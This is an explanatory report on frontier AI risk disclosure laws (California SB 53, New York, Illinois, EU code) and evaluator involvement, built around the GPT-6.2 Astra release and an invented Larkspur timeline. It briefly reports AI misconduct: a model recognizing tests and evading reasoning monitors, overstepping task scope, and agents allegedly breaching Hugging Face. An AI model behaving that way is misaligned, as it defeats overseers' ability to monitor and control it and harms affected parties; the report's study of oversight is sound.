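# Publishing Summaries of Catastrophic Risk Assessments and Disclosing the Role of Third-Party Evaluators in Frontier AI Releases

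## What these summaries are, who writes them and who uses them

A public summary of a catastrophic risk assessment is an AI developer's account of how it checked whether a new model could contribute to mass death or very large damage, and what it found. Developers of the most capable models often publish one at release, usually inside a much longer technical document. California law requires the largest of these developers to publish a summary and to disclose how far outside evaluators took part. Disclosing outside involvement matters because most of the evidence about a new model comes from the company that wants to sell it.

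### One release and the documents around it

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its most advanced model, on November 17, 2026, along with GPT-6.2 Sol. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company had held back the previous version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September, partly because it did not stay within the scope of its tasks well enough.

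The new model came with a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers training, the company's internal use of the models, safeguards, and capabilities in three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (roughly, the ability to do the research that produces better AI). Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who publishes as thezvi, reviewed the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and quoted its main findings. OpenAI judged that both models meet its "Critical" level for cybersecurity and its "High" level for biology and chemistry. Only Astra reached "High" for self-improvement, and it is the first model OpenAI has released outside the company to do so. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, the new model showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading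 the monitors that read its written reasoning.

Outside organizations supplied part of the evidence in the card. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and the security firm Irregular tested cyber capabilities. Sequitur Research and SecureBio tested biology capabilities. According to Mowshowitz, Sequitur found large improvements over the previous model, while SecureBio found some improvements and some regressions.

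SecureBio, a nonprofit, then published its own account on December 2. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) includes a test of whether an AI agent can get around the screening software that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. SecureBio tested several versions of the model, including one with OpenAI's biological classifiers (separate filters around the model) switched off. That version refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them under the same condition. SecureBio reported the problem before release, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with full production safeguards had refused every request throughout, so the problem mattered mainly for cases where someone bypasses the filters or OpenAI lifts them for a trusted user.

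AISI also published results. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* describes a simulated company network that the institute spent five months building and expected to withstand every 2026 model. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. AISI tested it without the public version's guardrails against cyberattacks.

### The basic terms

A *frontier model* usually means one of the most capable general-purpose models. California's lawmakers needed something they could measure, so they defined the term by computing power. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of Senate Bill 53 written shortly before it became law, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.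 Training compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, so the definition would exclude a smaller model with a dangerous ability.

*Catastrophic risk* has a narrow meaning in the same bill. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of these things:

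- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The legal definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from information that is already public in substantially similar form, harm from lawful federal government activity, and losses in share value. The harm must also come from a single incident, so a model that contributed to a hundred deaths in a hundred unrelated incidents would not meet the definition. System cards also cover subjects such as election integrity, child safety and political bias, so the catastrophic risk summary is one part of a longer document and readers may have to search for it.

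A *frontier AI framework* is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk across its models. Most frameworks set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which the developer believes a model needs stronger protection. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies it collected in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In biology, for instance, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and its Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Anthropic draws a similar line between "CB-1", for existing weapons, and "CB-2", for novel ones. Companies label their thresholds differently, and a reader cannot assume that one company's levels match another's.

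*Safeguards* are measures that limit harm once a model has a dangerous ability, such as training it to refuse, filters, monitoring and restrictions on who gets access. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had concluded that GPT-6 Astra, with suitable tools and access, could discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of hardened systems and work out how to attack them without a human directing each step. That ability met the Critical cyber threshold, which required stronger safeguards.

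A *third-party evaluator* is a person or body outside the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's evidence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* estimates that there are a few dozen such organizations worldwide. They differ in kind and in the work they do. SecureBio, for example, runs biology tests, and AISI is part of a government. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors who would examine the company's models and monitoring from inside.

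### Four documents

Statements about catastrophic risk turn up in four kinds of document.

| Document | Who writes it | When it appears | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | The developer | Standing policy, with periodic updates | Thresholds, planned tests, the safeguards each threshold calls for |
| System card (also model card or model report) | The developer, sometimes with passages by evaluators | At release | Tests and safeguards for one model, and the judgment on each threshold |
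| Risk report | The developer | Often periodic, without a tie to one release | An argument about how large the risk from the developer's models is |
| Evaluator's own report | The outside evaluator | Before, at or after release | What the evaluator tested, under what conditions, and what it found |

These documents rely on one another. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 assesses the model under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) as "low". The card refers readers to Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report for the reasoning. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had raised this rating from "very low" to "low", also citing the Risk Report, because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations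 had left the company less certain.

It can also be unclear whether a summary is the developer's or the evaluator's. METR tested Opus 5.5 before release, and its summary appears both in Anthropic's card and on METR's own site. METR (2026) explains that its staff wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final version. Anthropic wrote in its executive summary that external testing was consistent with its finding on AI research capabilities, while METR stated that it had not tried to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Both statements can be true, but a reader who saw only Anthropic's could easily take the testing as stronger confirmation than METR intended.

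### How the practice arose

The oldest of these documents is the model card. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, many of them then at Google, proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) as a short document describing a model's intended uses and how well it performs for different groups of people. The proposal did not focus on catastrophic risk, but the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023 included a test of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources, run by an outside team that later became METR.

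METR put forward the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that twelve companies had published policies by December 2025. All twelve policies covered some form of accountability and measures to limit misuse of a deployed model, but only eight set out conditions for halting development.

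These were voluntary promises. California's legislature tried to go further with SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He then asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a working group on what the state should do instead. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. *The California Report* takes no position on any particular bill. It proposes a "trust but verify" approach that would require companies to publish information about their systems, build on what industry already knows, and create ways for outsiders to check the companies' claims. Its recommendations include protection for whistleblowers and legal safe harbors for third-party evaluators.

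SB 53 was the legislature's attempt to act on those recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as much narrower than SB 1047 and as "very light-touch". The largest developers must summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, but the bill sets no quality standard for any of these. Lawmakers had also dropped an earlier requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The bill is therefore weaker on verification than on publication, and verification depends mostly on whistleblowers, incident reports, a ban on misleading statements, and whatever outside evaluation the companies choose to arrange and describe.

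### Who reads a summary, and for what

A regulator needs statements definite enough to compare with what the company did. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a vague statement is hard to prove false. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in the same week that the company announced its embedded assessors. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", including one in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators can start examining such a claim from a dated record of what the developer had tested and concluded.

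Researchers want to know how the tests were run. Stephen Turner, who blogs about biology and computing, read the biology pages of the GPT-6.2 card. His *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quotes OpenAI's disclosure that a test of whether the model can predict the outcome of experiments uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. From this a researcher can see, as they could not from a score alone, that the test is small and that the model is unlikely to have met the answers in training. Such detail is often missing. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group for evaluators, told NPR that "transparency is quite poor overall right now".

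Business customers have a different problem, because potential attackers can buy the model too. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* tells banks that OpenAI had limited its most capable cyber model to vetted security teams two weeks before the GPT-6.2 release, and that comparable capability was on open sale after it. A bank therefore needs to know which version it is buying, which version everyone else can buy, and which safeguards apply to each. AISI's test results do not answer these questions by themselves, because AISI tested the model with its public guardrails off.

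Journalists need a finding they can state in one sentence, along with the conditions under which it holds. The "five hours" in Engadget's headline was the time of the model's fastest run, and the median run took about 15 hours. The article gives both figures, but many people will have seen only the headline.

Rival developers also read these documents. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks, and that consensus is hard to know unless competitors publish what they do. Rivals can also look for hints on how to build a stronger model, which is one of the main worries about publishing too much.

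### Why publish, and why hold back

The case for publication starts from the fact that developers run the tests and hold the results, while the people who would suffer from a catastrophe see neither. Bommasani and colleagues argue that greater transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust, and they draw lessons from the history of consumer products, including tobacco. Cigarette makers had evidence from their own research that smoking was harmful, but they disputed the harm in public for decades. Much of that evidence came out only when lawsuits forced the companies to hand over their files. Tobacco companies also published a good deal about smoking and health, much of it misleading, so a duty to publish would have done little without someone able to check what they published.

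The comparison is weaker in one respect, because smoking was already killing people and researchers could count the deaths. An AI developer is estimating the chance of something that has not happened, using tests whose results may not hold in the real world. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results reveal much beyond the settings of the test. A company can therefore publish an honest summary that is wrong. That seems a reason to publish the uncertainty along with the result, and it makes outside scrutiny of the tests more valuable.

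Caution is warranted because publishing some true information does harm. A detailed account of how a model got past DNA screening could help someone do the same. Commercial secrets raise a related difficulty, as a METR study of Anthropic showed in November 2026. After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted much of the published version. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish explained the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive, and that explaining them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others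 to check. The two reasons deserve different weight, since the first protects the company and the second, if it is right, protects everyone. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason accounts for a given deletion.

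## Finding out what must be published, by whom and when

California's publication duties are in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which has been in force since January 1, 2026 and is short enough to read clause by clause. The definitions and penalties are in other sections of the same act, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Anyone working out a company's obligations needs to read both, because the deadline depends on the definition of "deploy" and the penalties apply to fewer companies than the duties do.

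### What each company must publish

A developer's duties depend on its revenue and on how much computing power it uses for training. Anyone who has trained or started training a frontier model is a "frontier developer". Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the threshold of 10^26 operations, so a model can reach it after its original training run. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A developer can therefore gain or lose "large" status on January 1 without changing its models.

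Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website. The report must give:

- the developer's website;
- a way for a person to contact the developer;
- the model's release date;
- the languages it supports;
- the kinds of output it produces (text, images and so on);
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

None of these items is about danger, and a company with revenue of $400 million could release the most capable model in the world without having to publish anything more. The exemption also covers small companies at the frontier, although the California Legislature explained in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies "behind the frontier". It conceded that such companies might need further legislation later.

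A large frontier developer must add summaries of four things:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it conducted under its frontier AI framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved;
- the other steps it took to fulfill the framework for this model.

Developers must summarize only the assessments they make under their own frameworks. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of third parties and the risks of internal use, but each company chooses its own thresholds and tests. Justine Gluck pointed out in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, an October 2025 analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, that SB 53 does not mandate any specific test. A company will therefore have little to summarize if its framework doesn't call for much testing.

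A large developer must comply with the framework it has published, and the state can penalize it if it doesn't. A company that promises to run a particular test before every release is then legally required to run it. This gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, even though the law is meant to produce information.

Likewise, a large developer must disclose outside evaluators' involvement but does not have to arrange it. Its framework must describe its approach to "using third parties", and it could write that it uses them when its staff think it worthwhile. It would then comply by reporting that no outsider had assessed the model. If its framework promised outside testing for every release, the same report would be evidence of a violation.

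### The deadline and the form

The report is due "before, or concurrently with" the deployment of a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A company can therefore send a model to outside testers without publishing anything, but a preview for only ten paying customers is a deployment.

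A developer can comply by publishing the required information in a larger document, such as a system card, instead of a separate one. A system card that left out the role of outside evaluators would not be enough. The law also encourages, but does not require, disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice, and it lets developers redact some material if they explain why.

Internal use does not count as deployment, so a company can use a powerful model itself for months without publishing a report on it. When OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, for instance, the law would have required a transparency report only if OpenAI had already let someone outside the company use the model.

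California requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing. The office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request. The public may therefore know least about a model while only its developer is using it.

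### False statements and penalties

No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. The ban also applies outside transparency reports, so a blog post or an interview could breach it.

An exception covers statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If a company says its model cannot help with a cyberattack, and sincerely believes it, but relies on a test that its engineers should have known was broken, a court could still find the statement unreasonable.

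A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a compliant document, makes a prohibited statement or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. For the smallest company in this category, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so the money alone is unlikely to change many decisions. Frontier developers below the revenue line face no civil penalty under these provisions, although they must still publish the basic report and avoid false statements.

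### Four terms without a definition

The act defines twelve terms for these provisions, but not "summary", "extent", "third-party evaluator" or "substantially modified". Much of the law's practical effect depends on what these four terms mean.

A *summary* could be one sentence stating that the company tested for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks and judged them acceptable, or it could be forty pages with scores, test conditions and doubts. The ban on misleading statements limits what a company can omit, since leaving out an alarming result might mislead, but it does not specify how much detail to give.

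*Extent* has the same problem. "Two outside organizations tested the model" describes an extent, and so does a paragraph naming the organizations, the version each received, how long they had it and what they concluded. Only the paragraph gives a reader enough information to judge how much the testing was worth.

It is also unclear who counts as a *third-party evaluator*. A government institute that runs its own tests presumably does. The seven academics whose unpublished results OpenAI used in a biology test are a harder case, because the company ran the test itself. The law sets no standard of independence either. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article reposted by a state senator's office, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free. Section 22757.12 does not specifically require developers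 to disclose such support.

The law lets the developer decide what counts as *substantially modified*, but its framework must explain how it decides when a change is large enough to need a new report. Outsiders can at least hold the company to its published rule. But a company could make many small updates, none substantial under its rule, and end up with a very different model and an old report.

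There is a reasonable case for leaving some of this open, because tests go out of date within months and a detailed statutory list could lock companies into bad ones. But the California Legislature also found that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", and the act gives no agency the power to set a standard for the summaries. The Office of Emergency Services can make rules about which federal incident-reporting requirements can replace California's. The Department of Technology must recommend updates each year, but only to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Without new legislation, court cases or industry practice will have to clarify the four missing terms.

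### New York

According to Gluck, the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but did not require a transparency report. Lawmakers then replaced it with a version much closer to California's law. The bill tracker LegiPlex (2026) dates the amendment's enactment to March 27, 2026.

New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law and requires the same four summaries by the same deadline. As in California, developers can meet this requirement with a system card. The amendments removed the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models.

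The act covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Companies that only use, host or build applications on other companies' models are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

The most important difference is that New York has a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office can adopt rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so it could specify what a "summary" must contain. It must also agree to any departure from the three-month schedule for confidential reports on internal use, whereas in California the developer specifies its own schedule.

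A large developer must also file a disclosure statement with the office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not the model's risks, and the developer must renew it at least every two years. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The maximum penalty for failing to publish, making false statements or breaching the framework is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

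### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the law's mandatory independent audit as the main addition to the template that California and New York share.

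The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the same four summaries from developers and also requires them to be machine-readable. Outsiders could then compare releases by computer, although this would still take a lot of work without a common set of fields.

LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) gives January 1, 2027 as the effective date, but the duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor begin on January 1, 2028. The transparency report has no separate start date. On a plain reading, a large developer that releases a model in Illinois during 2027 must publish summaries of assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. In practice, the company will already have a framework for California.

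From 2028, a large developer must retain an outside auditor every year. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days before the duty starts. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to the unredacted versions of published documents, but can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

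This is a compliance audit. The auditor examines whether the company has a proper framework, follows it and publishes what it must, and also assesses its internal controls. The auditor does not have to test a model, so a company could pass in a year when no outsider tested anything, provided that its framework promised no outside tests and its summaries disclosed that there were none. The audit is still valuable because someone outside the company will have compared the published summary with the unredacted documents. Penalties follow New York's scale, and skipping the audit is also a violation.

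### California's two laws about evaluators

On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two bills on who may check AI systems. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent verification organizations can assess models for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to certify verification organizations by January 1, 2028. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls SB 813 the first framework of its kind in the country.

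Neither bill directly fills the gap in SB 53. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) adds a new chapter to the Government Code but does not change section 22757.12. AB 1405 appears to be aimed at audits that another law already requires. A 2025 version described in the California State Assembly's *AB 1405* defined a "covered audit" as one that a state statute requires from an independent auditor, and SB 53 requires none. The bills are more likely to affect public summaries indirectly, because once certified organizations exist, readers will be able to ask why a company chose an evaluator without a certificate.

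### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, whatever the company's revenue. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

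The requirement to publish a summary of the risk assessment comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, not from the Act itself. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

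A signatory writes a *Model Report* for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report describes the model, the risk assessment and the safeguards, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company sends it to the AI Office by the time it places the model on the EU market, with no redactions except those required by national security law. The company may take up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

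Signatories publish only a summary of the Model Report, and only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary describes the results and safeguards at a high level, and the company can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the safeguards. A company does not have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a model already assessed. California's publication requirement is firmer because it applies to every new frontier model from a large developer.

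The code requires more outside evaluation than California does. In addition to running its own tests, a signatory must have adequately qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. It does not need them if the model is similarly safe or safer with regard to that risk. It can also go ahead without them if it searched early and found no one qualified, for example after a public call open for 20 business days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A company that used no outside evaluators must justify this in its Model Report, whereas in California it only has to state the fact.

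### Voluntary federal arrangements

The US federal government also examines models before release, but as of September 2026 it had not published the terms of its program. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the administration finalized the testing framework by early August and kept it confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results, or even say whether a company took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had submitted Astra and found the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework.

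This secrecy may conflict with state law. Federal testers who examine a model are plausibly third-party evaluators, in which case a large developer would have to include them when it describes the extent of outside involvement. But SB 53 permits redactions needed to comply with federal law or protect national security, and it doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. Outsiders can't tell whether either exception applies without seeing the framework's terms, so a report that mentions no federal testing doesn't prove that none happened.

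On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on safety. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. But a signatory that falsely claimed an auditor had approved its catastrophic risk controls could breach the state bans on misleading statements.

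### The duties side by side

| | Who is covered | What the public gets at release | Outside evaluation or audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (since January 1, 2026) | Frontier developers; only large ones owe the four summaries | Transparency report or system card | Disclosure of its extent, with no duty to have any | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
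| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 1, 2027) | Same thresholds | Same, with machine-readable summaries | Disclosure of its extent; annual compliance audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
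| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of models presumed to pose systemic risk above 10^25 operations | Summarized Model Report, where necessary | Expected from signatories, with two exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Federal testing framework (since August 2026) | Companies that volunteer | No required document | Government testing up to 30 days before release | None, because it is voluntary |
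| White House accord (September 2026) | Six signatories | No release report among the reported terms | External auditor | None, because it is voluntary |

### An invented release in early 2027

Suppose a company called Larkspur has trained a model, Larkspur 4, with 3 × 10^26 operations. Its 2026 revenue was $900 million, so it is a large frontier developer throughout 2027. It has signed the EU code and published a framework. It plans a preview for thirty business customers in California and New York, followed by a general release that includes the EU.

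- **Autumn 2026.** Larkspur notifies the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training will pass 10^25 operations. This is a notice to the regulator, and the company does not have to publish it.
- **By January 1, 2027.** Larkspur already operates an earlier frontier model in New York, so it files its disclosure statement with the state office.
- **January 4 to 29.** Two outside organizations test Larkspur 4. Access for evaluation is not deployment, and no public report is due.
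- **February 1.** The thirty customers get access. Larkspur must have its transparency report, with the four summaries, on its website by then. One system card can satisfy both states.
- **March 1.** The model goes on sale to everyone, including customers in the EU. The full Model Report is due at the AI Office. If Larkspur uses the extra time, it sends an interim report now and the full one by March 22, which is 15 business days later.
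- **Every three months.** Larkspur sends confidential summaries of its internal-use assessments to the Office of Emergency Services in California and, unless the office there agrees to another schedule, to New York's office.

The American deadline for Larkspur's report is February 1, when the preview launches, because the preview customers are third parties who will use the model. It would be easy to mistake March 1, when the public can buy the model, for the deadline. If the evaluators had not finished by February 1, Larkspur could still launch the preview, but its report would have to describe their involvement as it stood, without implying that their work was complete.

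If Larkspur continues training during February, it would have to apply the rule in its own framework to decide whether its March 1 release is substantially modified. If so, it must publish a second transparency report by that day. If not, the February report is still enough in both states, even if the outside evaluators have found something new since then. The EU code is stricter on this point, because it requires a signatory to update its Model Report when it has reason to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds.

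For the EU, Larkspur also has to decide whether to publish a summarized Model Report. It could reuse much of the February system card, but that card is based on California's definition of catastrophic risk, which sets casualty and damage thresholds that the EU's systemic risks do not have to meet.

If Larkspur added one Illinois customer to the preview, it would have to produce that state's disclosure statement and, on the plain reading of the law's dates, the machine-readable summaries on February 1. The first audit would follow in 2028. If Larkspur had instead earned $400 million in 2026, its reports in all three states would need only the seven basic items, but it would still have to give the AI Office the same Model Report.

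## Stating the risk, the result and the decision to release

The invented company Larkspur could try to satisfy California's law with one sentence: "We assessed Larkspur 4 for catastrophic risks under our framework and found them acceptable." Nobody outside the company could check that sentence or argue with it. To follow the company's reasoning, a reader needs to know:

- which risks the company assessed, and which it left out;
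- the threat model, meaning who could do what harm with the model, and how;
- the capability threshold, in its exact wording;
- the result against that threshold;
- the safeguards the company relies on;
- how much risk it thinks remains;
- who decided to release the model, and on what grounds;
- what evidence would change the conclusion.

SB 53 requires summaries of the assessments and their results, which could cover the first four items if the company writes them well. It does not expressly require the company to estimate the remaining risk, explain its decision or say what would change that decision.

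METR addressed the same problem on June 27, 2025, while SB 53 was still a bill, in a note called *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* On its *Featured Research* page, METR describes the note as covering areas for risk transparency and specific technical questions that a developer could answer. Such questions add to the statutory minimum, which covers only assessments under the company's own framework. If an outsider wrote the questions, readers could at least see when a company had left one unanswered.

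METR called the note preliminary and below its usual publication standard. According to a machine-written summary, PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR also recognized that developers who must publish what they find may avoid looking, and that disclosures may leak competitive information. METR therefore suggested that developers could share some answers only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. California's confidential reports on internal use are a version of this, but they go only to a state office.

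### Which risks the company assessed

Three developers have published long documents on catastrophic risk, and they do not cover the same risks.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is 186 pages long and covers the period up to July 15. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post about it, lists the report's three threat models: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and the production of chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) assesses biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) names four domains, including harmful manipulation, and calls its approach to misalignment exploratory.

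| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes, together with radiological and nuclear |
| Cyberattacks | Not a core threat model | Yes | Yes |
| AI that does AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misalignment | Yes | Yes, partly as a source of cyber harm | Exploratory |
| Harmful manipulation | Not a core threat model | Not a separate category | Yes |

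Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, criticized the gap in Anthropic's column, calling it odd to leave cyber risk out of the core threat models. He understood the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thought that in practice a company has to deal with them. That argument is hard to reconcile with California's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers some cyberattacks. OpenAI also lists an intrusion into the international financial system, with losses of several billion dollars, among its catastrophic scenarios. The omission does not by itself break California law, because a periodic risk report is not the document the state requires at release. But a company that leaves out a risk its rivals rank among the most serious should explain why to readers.

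The report is also broader than a system card because it covers models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz reports that one of them, "Model 2", scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had no current plans to release Model 2 externally. A company that published summaries only when it released a model might never mention such a model.

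Google DeepMind's report, on Gemini 3 Pro, is the oldest of the three. In late July 2026 it was still the only such report listed on the company's frontier safety page, although the company had updated its framework in April. The update introduced "Tracked Capability Levels", which sit below the main thresholds. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company starts a proportionate assessment and adds safeguards at these levels. The Gemini 3 Pro report predates them, so it cannot show how they work in practice.

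### The threat model and the threshold

A threat model explains how an ability could lead to harm. "The model is good at hacking" is incomplete because it doesn't identify who would be hurt. For Astra, OpenAI described two routes to severe cyber harm. A malicious person could use the model to attack well-protected systems, or the model could take harmful actions that nobody had authorized.

OpenAI added three scenarios for malicious use to the system card: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and the financial intrusion mentioned above. For each one, the company asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort that an attacker needs. It considers well-resourced attackers and smaller groups, and allows for someone splitting a harmful project into harmless-looking requests across several accounts.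 OpenAI also wrote three detailed scenarios for biology but showed them only to selected outsiders, because it thought publishing them could help an attacker.

The threshold then sets how much ability is too much. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can, without human intervention, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

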